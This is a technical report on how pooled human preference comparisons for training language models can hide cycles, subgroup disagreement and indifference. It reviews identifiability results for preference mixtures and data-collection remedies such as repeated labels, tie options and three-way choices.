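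The triangle inequality and weak transitivity can each hold without the other. The adviser's choices satisfy the triangle inequality but violate weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His choices satisfy weak transitivity, but no mixture of rankings could produce them, because any mixture that matches the first two percentages must rank A over C at least 80% of the time.

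They reviewed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations of the triangle inequalities were no more common than the roughly 5% that their test would produce by chance. This supports the assumption of consistent rankings, although the standard for consistency is fairly lenient because a mixture allows the ranking to change between any two choices.

The dispute has continued. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that the mixture approach assumes a person draws a ranking at random for each choice. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that later attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern mostly failed. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individual datasets that violated weak transitivity in the way one of Tversky's models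 predicts. A mixture of rankings can also violate weak transitivity, so these violations do not refute the mixture explanation. None of these studies involved long written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators.

### Cycles in people's votes on language models

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked four sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena for several kinds of structure.

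| Task | Majority cycle in the observed win rates | Strictest transitivity condition that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images from text | Yes | None |
| Answering questions about images | Yes | None |
| Answering in text | No | Moderate |
| Answering with web search | No | Weak |

Every set had a Condorcet winner, so none of the cycles included the best model. In the set on questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in turn beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three.

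The image-generation set compares eight models, which form 56 triples. The published win rates, rounded to whole percentages, contain one cycle, and its margins are narrow. Model B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52% and C beats B 51%. The top model beats every other at least 60% of the time. Unless each pair had many thousands of votes, sampling error alone could easily produce this cycle.

Sampling error creates many more cycles when there are few votes per pair. If three responses have the weights 2.25, 1.5 and 1 from the earlier example, and one person judges each pair, the responses form a cycle 22% of the time even though the population has none. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calculates how many cyclic triples to expect when the Bradley–Terry model is true and the scores are evenly spaced. With one comparison per pair, the expected number grows in proportion to the number of items, while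 the total number of triples grows with the cube of the number of items. Nearly all the cycles involve items with similar scores, so we should expect noise to produce a few cycles among such items. As Toyoda points out, finding no cycle in a dataset does not establish that the population has none.

Xing found a small excess of circulating log-odds in Arena votes. The excess remained with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, and the estimate was largest for coding prompts. This is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but the majorities could still have a consistent order.

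Even a well-established cycle between language models would not show that majorities cycle over responses to a single prompt, because a model's win rate averages over prompts as well as people. Suppose everyone agrees that the best-to-worst order of models A, B and C is A, B, C on every coding prompt, B, C, A on every writing prompt and C, A, B on every medical prompt. If each kind makes up a third of the prompts, the models form a Condorcet cycle. The models can also have a clear overall order while majorities cycle on many individual prompts.

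To measure cycles directly, a developer would need many people to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Large datasets don't necessarily include such comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but nearly all come from a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. That dataset counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Because the preferred comment always has the higher score, these preferences can't form a cycle, even if the voters' majority preferences do. How often majorities cycle over responses to a single prompt is still an open question.

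### AI judges and AI choosers

Jahan and colleagues measured cycles in the judgements of three AI systems and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. They count only triples whose first two choices leave a cycle possible, so a judge that chose at random would have a rate of 50%. They give no matching rate for people.

An average rate can also hide where the cycles occur. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For every judge, the median document had no cycles. Most of the cycles came from a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality.

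The number of cycles also doesn't show how far a set of choices is from being consistent. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks 102 options from 101 down to 0 but makes one choice that contradicts the ranking. Picking option 0 over option 2 creates one cycle, while picking option 0 over option 101 creates 100. In either case, reversing that one choice would restore consistency.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* studies the preferences of AI systems themselves. Seven open-weight models chose between every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which covered jokes, moral dilemmas, US city populations and isotope half-lives. Their choices still violated strong transitivity when the prompt wording and option order were held fixed. Most of these violations need not be cycles, although the earlier example of the athlete, the executive and the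 old woman is one.

The proposed explanation, which resembles Condorcet's, is that a model answers each time according to one of several consistent orderings, and pooling the answers makes them look inconsistent. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted the results for unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The paper acknowledges that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

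Several orderings may not reflect several sets of values. In the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city population, Denver came third in two and 41st in the most common one, though it is the 19th largest city in the country. Cities have a true order by population, so at least some of these orderings must be wrong. Jokes and moral dilemmas have no such order to check against, so the choices alone can't show whether a second ordering is a different point of view or a recurring error.

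## Populations made up of different types of user

In Condorcet's example the groups disagree, but everyone within a group answers by the same fixed ranking. A more realistic model lets people waver too. Each user type has its own utility for every response, and people of that type choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. If a share α_k of the population belongs to type k, and u_k(x, y) is what response y is worth to people of that type, the win rate is

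P(y ≻ y' | x) = Σ_k α_k · σ( u_k(x, y) − u_k(x, y') ).

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) represents a population's preferences as an average over types of user. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a general distribution of utilities instead, so no two people need to have the same utility function. Both papers average choice probabilities. Because the logistic function is curved, the average usually differs from the choice probability of someone with the average utilities.

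Suppose half the population gives responses a, b and c utilities of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half is indifferent. In the first half, a beats b 88.1% of the time, b beats c equally often, and a beats c 98.2% of the time. The indifferent half splits evenly on every pair. The population's win rates are therefore 69.0%, 69.0% and 74.1%, but given the first two, Bradley–Terry would require the third to be 83.3%. Under Bradley–Terry, win rates approach 100% as the score gap grows, but here they can't exceed 75% because half the population chooses at random.

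If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts win rates of 0.652, 0.652 and 0.779, however much data the developer collects. It ranks the responses correctly but gets all three win rates wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model can't, in general, represent a mixture of such models.

Some mixtures depart much further from the model. If Condorcet's three groups give their first, second and third choices utilities of 8, 4 and 0, each response in the cycle beats the next about 65% of the time, which violates even weak transitivity. Other mixtures satisfy Bradley–Terry exactly, so a good fit is not evidence that people agree. If half the population has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 and the other half has 0, 2 and 4, every win rate is 50%, and equal scores fit perfectly.

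### Ways of representing the differences

The simplest approach assumes a fixed number of types. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a separate policy for each type without knowing which annotators belong to which type. Their method estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type from their labels, then retrains each type's policy with more weight on the annotators likely to belong to that type. It repeats both steps.

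The first step works much better with several labels from each person. Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator gives a label that the first type would give 80% of the time and the second 40%. The annotator then has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type, which rises to 89% after three such labels. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably vary continuously, so the types are an approximation.

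Economists have modelled continuous variation in preferences since about 1980, when they used such models to study demand for cars. In their random-coefficients model, also called mixed logit, a response has a list of features ψ(x, y), such as relevance, informativeness and style. Each person has a list of weights w, and the response's utility to that person is w · ψ(x, y). The weights follow some distribution across the population. The model assumes that the developer has listed the features people care about and that their contributions add up.

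People may also agree about which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises earlier methods for letting people's preferences differ but assuming that everyone's are equally strong. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), MixDPO averages the choice probabilities over a learned distribution of sensitivities. The first example above is a simple case in which half the population responds fully to the utility gaps and the other half doesn't respond at all. If people differ only in this way, the win rate still depends only on the score gap, so the variation has the same effect as a different noise law.

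*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each person as a blend of a few prototypes. In one version, each person has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of the prototypes' ideal points, and prefers responses closer to it. In the other, each person's utility function is a weighted average of the prototypes' utility functions. Once the model has learned the prototypes, it only has to estimate a new user's weights. On a dataset of summaries in which most users preferred longer ones and a minority preferred shorter ones, PAL predicted new users' choices with 92% accuracy after ten comparisons from each, compared with 55% for ordinary DPO. Length determined the preferences in this dataset, which made the users unusually easy to tell apart. The method also requires data that records which user made each comparison.

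Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, doesn't model individual people. It gives each response a distribution of scores to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In the normal version, response y has a mean score μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y), and its win rate is

P(y ≻ y' | x) = Φ( [μ(y) − μ(y')] / √(s(y)² + s(y')²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. The categorical version instead learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Both versions draw the two scores independently, so they can't represent whether the people who like one response also like the other.

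| Representation | What varies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Finite types | The whole utility function | Everyone belongs to one of a few groups |
| Random coefficients | The weights on features | The listed features determine utility |
| Prototypes | The blend of prototypes | Nobody's preferences lie outside the blends |
| Distributional preference learning | The score of each response | Scores of different responses are independent |

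### Different populations with the same win rates

Suppose half of people rank three responses abc, from best to worst, and the other half rank them cba. Every pair splits 50–50. The same thing happens if half rank them acb and half bca, or if everyone is indifferent. No number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish these three populations. A developer who could let users choose between two responses would want to offer a and c to the first population, a and b to the second, and any two to the third.

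This problem also arises in populations that aren't evenly split. Suppose 5% of people rank the responses acb and another 5% rank them bca. Replacing these people with 5% who rank them abc and 5% who rank them cba leaves every win rate the same, whatever the other 90% prefer.

The win rates in this section's first example (0.690, 0.690 and 0.741) could also come from a population in which 75% of people have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 and 25% have 0, 2 and 4. This is because one person of each type together produce the same even split as two indifferent people. A quarter of this population considers response a the worst of the three, whereas nobody in the original population objects to it.

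Win rates do rule out some populations. If a beats b and b beats c, each 70% of the time, and everyone answers by a ranking, at least 40% of people must rank the responses abc. If a also beats c 70% of the time, at most 70% can rank them abc, and if 70% do, everyone else must rank them cba. Sher, Fox and colleagues show how to calculate such bounds by linear programming when consumers choose from different sets of products (*Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices*).

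*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method that fits a small set of reward models so that their combined choices match the observed win rates. These models can match the win rates without corresponding to real groups. In the 50–50 example, one model that ranks the responses abc and another that ranks them cba would match the win rates perfectly, even if the real groups ranked them acb and bca. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers another ambiguity, in which some of the apparent disagreement comes from people who had no preference but had to choose anyway.

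### When a mixture can be identified

We can learn more about a mixture from the data if we restrict the preferences each type can have. Most known results concern the Luce ranking model from the previous section, usually called Plackett–Luce. In a mixture of these models, each type draws rankings using its own weights. For pairs of responses, Plackett–Luce reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The results use two standards. A mixture model is strictly identifiable if no two different mixtures produce the same data, ignoring the order of the types. It is generically identifiable if any exceptions are so rare that a mixture with randomly chosen parameters has zero probability of being one. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) studied complete rankings in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends the negative results to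 less complete data, including pairs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved the positive result for pairs in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*.

| Data from each person | Types and responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | k types (two or more), at most 2k − 1 responses | Not strictly identifiable |
| Complete ranking | Two types, four or more responses | Strictly identifiable |
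| Complete ranking | Up to 24 types, ten responses | Generically identifiable |
| One comparison | Two or more types, any number of responses | Not strictly identifiable |
| One comparison | Two types, five or more responses | Generically identifiable |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the first result affects a published analysis of an Irish election. The analysis fitted four types to voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Four types aren't strictly identifiable with fewer than eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the same ballots equally well.

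The last row of the table is more surprising, because it means we can identify two user types from anonymous pairs. Counting unknowns shows why this takes five responses. With n responses, each type has n − 1 unknown utility gaps, and the share of people in the first type is one more unknown, which makes 2n − 1 in total. Four responses give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used computer algebra to solve one example with five responses. They found only two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with the types' labels swapped. They then used algebraic geometry to prove that this holds for almost all mixtures of two types.

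The exceptions include populations whose two types have exactly opposite utilities. As we saw, one with a 75–25 split has the same win rates as one in which half of people are indifferent, and adding more responses doesn't help tell them apart. Exact opposites may be rare, but when types are nearly opposite, very different mixtures have nearly identical win rates, and distinguishing them could take an impractical amount of data.

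The theorem also assumes that there are exactly two types of user and that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right for each. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of more than two types. Gölz and colleagues allow any distribution of utilities, and write that there is no hope of clustering unlabelled users who may each supply only one comparison. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example with two annotators in which a model with the correct form recovers each annotator's preferences without information about who gave which label. However, a developer would need some other reason to believe that the assumed form was correct.

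A different assumption can make a continuous distribution identifiable. Suppose responses differ only in length, and everyone chooses the response whose length is closer to their ideal. The win rate of a 100-word response over a 200-word one is the share of people whose ideal is below 150 words. Comparing 200 words with 300 gives the share whose ideal is below 250. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the share whose ideal is between 150 and 250 words, and comparing more lengths fills in the rest of the distribution. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) studies ideal-point models with only one answer per person. It estimates the share of people whose ideal lies in each region, because one answer isn't enough to locate any individual's ideal.

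### Simulations with opposed groups

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the effect of opposite types with simulated users who had one of three personalities. The first two were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. With one comparison per user, the best policy their method produced for each of these two groups predicted that group's choices with 52% and 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. Policies trained on large datasets with the true personality labels reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, which had no opposite, accuracy was 65% with their method and 71% with the true labels.

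*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (ICML 2026) makes the broader claim that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't identify both the make-up of the subgroups and what each one prefers, regardless of sample size. It supports this with a simulation of two groups that follow the Bradley–Terry model and have opposing preferences over five attributes.

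A single model fitted to the pooled comparisons gave all five attributes weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences (a typical error of about 9 percentage points) but 0.06 to 0.07 for the preferences within each group (about 25 percentage points). A second simulation varied how much the groups differed, and the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

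All these data are synthetic, so they don't show how strongly real groups of annotators conflict. The simulation also doesn't demonstrate the failure of identification claimed in the title, because a model with one score per response can't describe two opposed groups even when the data would identify both. That claim is too broad for populations with exactly two Bradley–Terry types, since Zhang and colleagues prove that five responses are generically enough to identify both types. The claim does hold when the two types are exact opposites and when the distribution of preferences is unrestricted.

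The position paper recommends that work on diverse preferences disclose the composition of subgroups, report results within each subgroup, measure the identification gap, and test how much the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture. This last test would be especially useful when the labels are anonymous, because the assumed mixture may then determine which groups the method finds.

### What determines the spread of scores

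Distributional preference learning seems to avoid the problem of identifying groups, because it estimates only how much each response's score varies. Comparisons contain some information about this variation. Suppose responses A, B and D have mean scores of 1, 0 and 0. A and B have standard deviations of 0.5, while D, which people tend to love or hate, has a standard deviation of 3. B and D each beat the other half the time, but A beats B 92% of the time and D only 63% of the time. The version of the method that assumes normally distributed scores can therefore infer that D's scores vary more than B's.

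The same win rates could have other causes. People might agree about D on average but change their minds about it from one occasion to the next. Or A might resemble B more than it resembles D, which would make the comparison between A and B more decisive. Distributional preference learning attributes the whole pattern to the spread of D's score.

The method also needs comparisons among enough responses to each prompt. With n responses, the normal version has n means and n standard deviations, but only 2n − 2 of these numbers matter because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Getting that many win rates takes at least four responses. HH-RLHF has only two responses per conversation, so the estimated spread depends on how the network generalises between texts. If all the means are equal, every win rate is 50% whatever the standard deviations are, so even unlimited comparisons of many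 responses can't reveal the spread. In the population split between abc and cba, the method therefore can't distinguish strong disagreement from none.

The assumption of independence is just as important. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose utilities are normally distributed but may be correlated between responses. It proves that, with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise win rates. A win rate depends only on the gap between two means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utility. If we move the means slightly, we can adjust these standard deviations to keep every ratio the same. Requiring independence removes most of this freedom, because the standard deviation for each pair is then determined by the standard deviations of its two responses.

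Win rates don't in general identify even the variation in people's utility gaps. The variance of the gap between a and c is 4 in the population where half of people have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 and half are indifferent, but 12 in the 75–25 population, which has the same win rates.

The shape of the distribution also limits which win rates the model can produce. The normal version is a case of He and Natenzon's model in which the distance between two responses is √(s(y)² + s(y')²), so it always satisfies moderate transitivity and can't represent a majority cycle. The categorical version can represent a cycle. For example, three responses might each take one of three scores with equal probability: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 56% of the time.

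Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the spread with r², the share of total score variance that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. The remaining share is meant to measure the effect of hidden context. They trained both versions on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on the two combined.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
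|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detect more hidden context in the combined data, as they should, because neither takes the annotators' criterion as an input. But for the helpfulness data, hidden context accounts for 11% of the variance under the normal version and 37% under the categorical one. If the calculation covers responses to different prompts, r² also depends on the arbitrary constant added to each prompt's scores. r² is therefore safer for comparing datasets under one version of the model than for measuring the amount of disagreement in a population.

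Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the conditions under which their method recovers the true distribution of utilities. In a synthetic test, they used a single hidden variable to set the utility of some responses to either high or zero. The method correctly assigned those responses a wide spread, even though their shared dependence on that variable violates the assumption of independence.

The estimated spread also helped detect harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of prompts. They then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. The rate fell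 to 20% with the normal version and 13% with the categorical version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%.

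## Feedback that separates the sources of disagreement

Distributional preference learning infers disagreement from the pattern of win rates, so its results depend heavily on assumptions about the scores. A developer can rely less on these assumptions by collecting other kinds of data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out which data would be enough, taking one pair of responses at a time.

In its model, each annotator has a stable type. On any given occasion the annotator prefers A (scored +1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0), perhaps because the responses seem equally good or too different to compare. Three quantities describe the population:

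- The mean direction, μ, is the average answer over people and occasions.
- The lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in their own average answers.
- The share with no strict preference, α, is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator answers 0.

If everyone has to choose, and people with no preference toss a fair coin, A's win rate is (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous labels therefore identify μ. They only put limits on the other two quantities:

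α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Both limits come from averaging individual bounds over the population. Someone who has no preference a fraction *a* of the time can't have an average answer larger than 1 − *a* in either direction, and the square of that average can't exceed 1 − *a* either. Every combination within the limits is possible, so more anonymous labels can't narrow the range.

For a win rate of 70%, μ is 0.4. The share with no preference can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and if it is 0, lasting disagreement can be anything from 0 to 0.84. The two ends of that second range are the wavering and divided populations from the start of this report. An even split leaves the most room, and three very different populations can produce it:

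| Population | μ | τ | α | Chance that one person answers differently the second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A half the time and B half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A developer might treat the disagreement as noise in the first population, personalise the assistant in the second, and ask a better question in the third. But the anonymous labels have the same distribution in all three, so any rule that uses only these labels to distinguish two of the populations must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

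### Asking the same person twice

Let p be the probability that a particular person picks A, and let p̄ be its average over the population, which is A's win rate. Two people drawn at random give different answers with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). One person who answers twice gives different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 2p̄ − 2E[p²] over the population. The difference between these two rates is

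2( E[p²] − p̄² ) = 2 Var(p) = τ/2.

The last step holds because an annotator's average answer on the scale from −1 to +1 is 2p − 1, which has four times the variance of p. The rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate within an annotator is therefore half of τ. With a win rate of 70%, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time, the gap is 22 percentage points and τ is 0.44.

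Asking people to repeat a comparison gives an upper bound on α, the share with no strict preference, but not its exact value. If people with no strict preference answer by coin toss, they contradict themselves half the time, so α is at most twice the overall rate of contradiction.

The formula assumes that each person's type stays the same between the two questions and that, given the type, the two answers are independent. An annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which violates the second assumption and makes the estimate of τ too large. Suppose everyone wavers, choosing A 70% of the time, but half of the annotators repeat their first answer from memory. The rate of self-contradiction falls from 42% to 21%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.42 when the true value is 0.

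Waiting longer before the second question reduces this problem but gives people's circumstances time to change. The adviser in the earlier example, who picks whichever meeting place is closer to that day's classroom, would answer consistently within a day but not across a week, so whether her preference counts as lasting depends on the interval. The developer should also reshuffle the responses. Otherwise someone who always picks the first response would give the same answer twice and appear to have a lasting preference.

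Measuring τ for a single pair takes many people. If 100 annotators each answer twice, the standard error can be as large as 0.1 even when the win rate is known. Estimating the average τ across a dataset takes only three labels per pair, two from one annotator and one from another, provided the developer assigns annotators at random and has enough pairs.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

If annotators can report no preference, the share who do so is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. These shares do not determine τ. If 40% choose A, 40% choose B and 20% report no preference, τ could be 0 if everyone answers at random in those proportions, or as high as 0.8 if each person always gives the same answer.

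*What Does Disagreement Mean?* simulated annotators labelling 360 pairs of three kinds, with matching win rates. Some pairs had high lasting disagreement, some had many people with no preference, and some had little of either. Repeated labels identified the first kind and the option to decline identified the second, but distinguishing all three required both. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the simulations test the mathematics but not whether real people behave as the model assumes. Real annotators might decline in order to avoid a difficult judgement, which would inflate the estimate of α.

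Letting people decline to choose also protects the estimate of μ from bias in how people without a preference choose. The analysis so far assumes that they pick at random with equal probability when forced to choose, but they might instead tend to pick the longer response. If half the population has no preference and picks the longer response 80% of the time, and the other half is evenly divided, the longer response wins 65% of comparisons. A developer who sees that win rate but knows nothing about how people without a preference choose can't even rule out that everyone with a preference favours the shorter response.

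A single "no preference" button groups people who find the responses equally good with people who can't compare them. Separate buttons would show what share of people is in each group. Asking the same people twice, with the option to decline both times, would also show whether certain people habitually decline and whether their preferences differ from everyone else's.

Training methods need a model of ties to use such answers. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, A wins with probability σ(r − r' − t), where r and r' are the scores of A and B. B wins with probability σ(r' − r − t), and the rest are ties. The threshold t represents how large a difference must be before people notice it. In Davidson's 1970 model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

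The choice of model affects whether a developer can safely discard ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining answers still follow Bradley–Terry with the same scores, but under Rao and Kupper's, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps between scores. For example, if equally good responses tie 20% of the time, a true score gap of 1.10 becomes 1.30.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. When they gave ordinary DPO closely matched pairs with one response labelled the winner, task performance fell. The two modified versions, which treated these pairs as ties, avoided this drop. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) used a threshold like Rao and Kupper's and found that their method predicted preferences better than ordinary DPO.

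Both experiments defined ties by automatic measures, such as equal quality scores from GPT-4, so they show that training can use ties but not what people mean by them. Both tie models also give each response a single score, so they would fit the 40–40–20 example with two equal scores whether people were wavering or belonged to groups with opposite preferences.

### Causes of disagreement in real data

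A developer who knows τ and α still doesn't know why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* cites *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study of real preference datasets by Michael Zhang and colleagues. They found that disagreement often came from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals, not just from annotators' mistakes.

An underspecified prompt can contribute to all three quantities. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary without giving a length. Annotators with settled but different ideas about the right length will keep disagreeing with each other. Those who guess afresh each time will appear to waver, and those who can't tell what the user wanted may decline to choose.

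High lasting disagreement could come from differences in people's values, but it could equally come from stable differences in how they read the task, such as what they take "helpful" to mean. Repeating the question can't separate these explanations. Asking it again with clearer instructions would give some evidence, because disagreement about what the task means should then shrink.

### Choosing among three responses

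Repeats and ties measure disagreement about one pair of responses, but they don't show how preferences over different responses are related, such as whether people who like A also like C. Chidambaram and colleagues study this question in the random-coefficients model, where the aim is to learn how the weights w that people give to a response's features vary across the population.

Their negative result assumes an unlimited number of people who each make exactly one comparison between two responses. The proof uses a population split evenly between opposite weights, w and −w, where every win rate is 50% whatever w is. This is consistent with the finding that anonymous pairs generically identify two user types, because exact opposites are among the rare exceptions described in the previous section.

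If each person instead picks the best of three responses, one choice per person can be enough. Take the two populations from the previous section that have identical win rates. In one, half of people have utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for responses a, b and c, and half are indifferent. In the other, 75% have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, and 25% have 0, 2 and 4. If annotators see all three responses at once and choose by Luce's rule, their first choices differ:

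| Population | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a clear ranking, half indifferent | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| 75% with one ranking, 25% with the reverse | 65% | 12% | 23% |

In the second population, hardly anyone considers b the best, because it is everyone's second choice. Pairwise win rates conceal this.

The general theorem comes from a 2012 economics paper by Fox, Kim and colleagues. It states that first choices from three or more options identify the whole distribution of w, without assuming a fixed number of types, under these conditions:

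- The random-coefficients model is correct, and choices follow Luce's rule with exponentials of the utilities as weights.
- Extreme weights are rare enough. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of the responses vary in every direction around zero.
- The prompts and responses that people see don't depend on their weights.

The last condition fails if people write their own prompts and those prompts reflect their preferences. Near-duplicate responses would also be a problem, because Luce's rule doesn't account for similarity, as the two-bus example shows.

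Chidambaram and colleagues write that binary comparisons can't recover the distribution of preferences even from infinitely many users with "finite observations per user", but they prove this only for one observation per user. Two comparisons from the same person can distinguish some populations that one comparison per person can't. Suppose half of people have a utility gap of 2 in favour of A and half have the same gap in favour of B. A person asked twice would give the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent.

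Under the theorem's conditions, two linked comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of w, given unlimited people and enough variety in the pairs. A person's choice probability minus one half changes sign when their weights do, so single comparisons identify only the odd moments of the distribution, such as its mean. Multiplying this difference for one comparison by the difference for another from the same person cancels the sign change, so linked comparisons also identify the even moments, such as the variance. Asking someone to pick the best of three responses also provides linked comparisons, because it shows that they preferred one response to both others.

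Learning the distribution of weights is easier than learning a particular person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that to learn one person's weights, the developer needs that person to compare at least as many independent pairs as there are features, and must know the probability of each choice, not just one label per pair. For a language model with thousands of features, that would take far more labels than any annotator will supply.

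### Learning the groups and their policies together

The previous section outlined Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, which alternates between sorting annotators into types and retraining a policy for each type. It starts with K copies of the language model and equal shares for the K types. The probability γ that annotator i belongs to type k comes from Bayes' rule:

γ_ik ∝ η_k · ∏_j P_k(choice j of annotator i),

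where η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population and P_k is the choice probability implied by type k's policy. The average of these probabilities over annotators becomes the new share. The method also accepts choices among three responses, by comparing the chosen response with both rejected ones in a single formula.

The result can depend on the starting point, so the researchers first grouped annotators with a simple clustering method. They also chose K by testing different values on detailed preferences from each group. A developer would need some annotators with many labels to do the same.

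They tested the effect of a third option on the simulated personalities from the previous section. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted its choices:

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One choice among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Large dataset with true labels | 76% | 77% | 71% |

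The third option improved results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but those results remained far below the ones achieved with the true labels. Identification doesn't guarantee that a training method will find the answer from a limited sample.

A second experiment gave each of 1,500 simulated users 32 poll questions, with answers drawn from national survey results. Compared with ordinary DPO, EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain (from 68.1% to 71.0%) and Pakistan (75.4% to 76.7%), but lowered it for Indonesia (73.2% to 71.5%) and Mexico (75.4% to 74.7%). Its policies separated preferred answers from rejected ones by a wider margin in all four countries. The simulation drew each user's answers independently from their country's results, so unlike real people, users from the same country had no individual views that carried over from one question to the next.

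### Correcting one policy with paired labels

Linked labels can also improve a single policy that serves everyone. Shirali and colleagues aim to maximise average utility, which gives each person equal weight. Ordinary DPO does not do this because it treats the win rate as if everyone had the average utility gap. When people differ, the win rate is usually closer to 50% than the average gap implies, so DPO underestimates the gap.

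Their correction adds a term for how much people differ:

win rate ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ σ''(Δ) · V.

Here Δ is the average utility gap, V is the variance of the gap across user types, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. They prove that a very broad class of estimators, including most practical learning methods, can't estimate V consistently from anonymous labels. Paired labels make it possible to estimate V. The variance of people's choice probabilities, τ/4 in the earlier notation, equals the chance that one person would pick A twice minus the square of A's win rate. Dividing this variance by σ'(Δ)², the squared slope of the logistic function, approximates V.

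The method doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. The developer can train a model on pairs of labels from the same person, even if the two labels concern different prompts, and then use it to predict how often a person would pick A both times if asked the same question twice. This avoids the problem of people remembering their first answer, but the estimate depends on how well the model generalises from different questions to identical ones.

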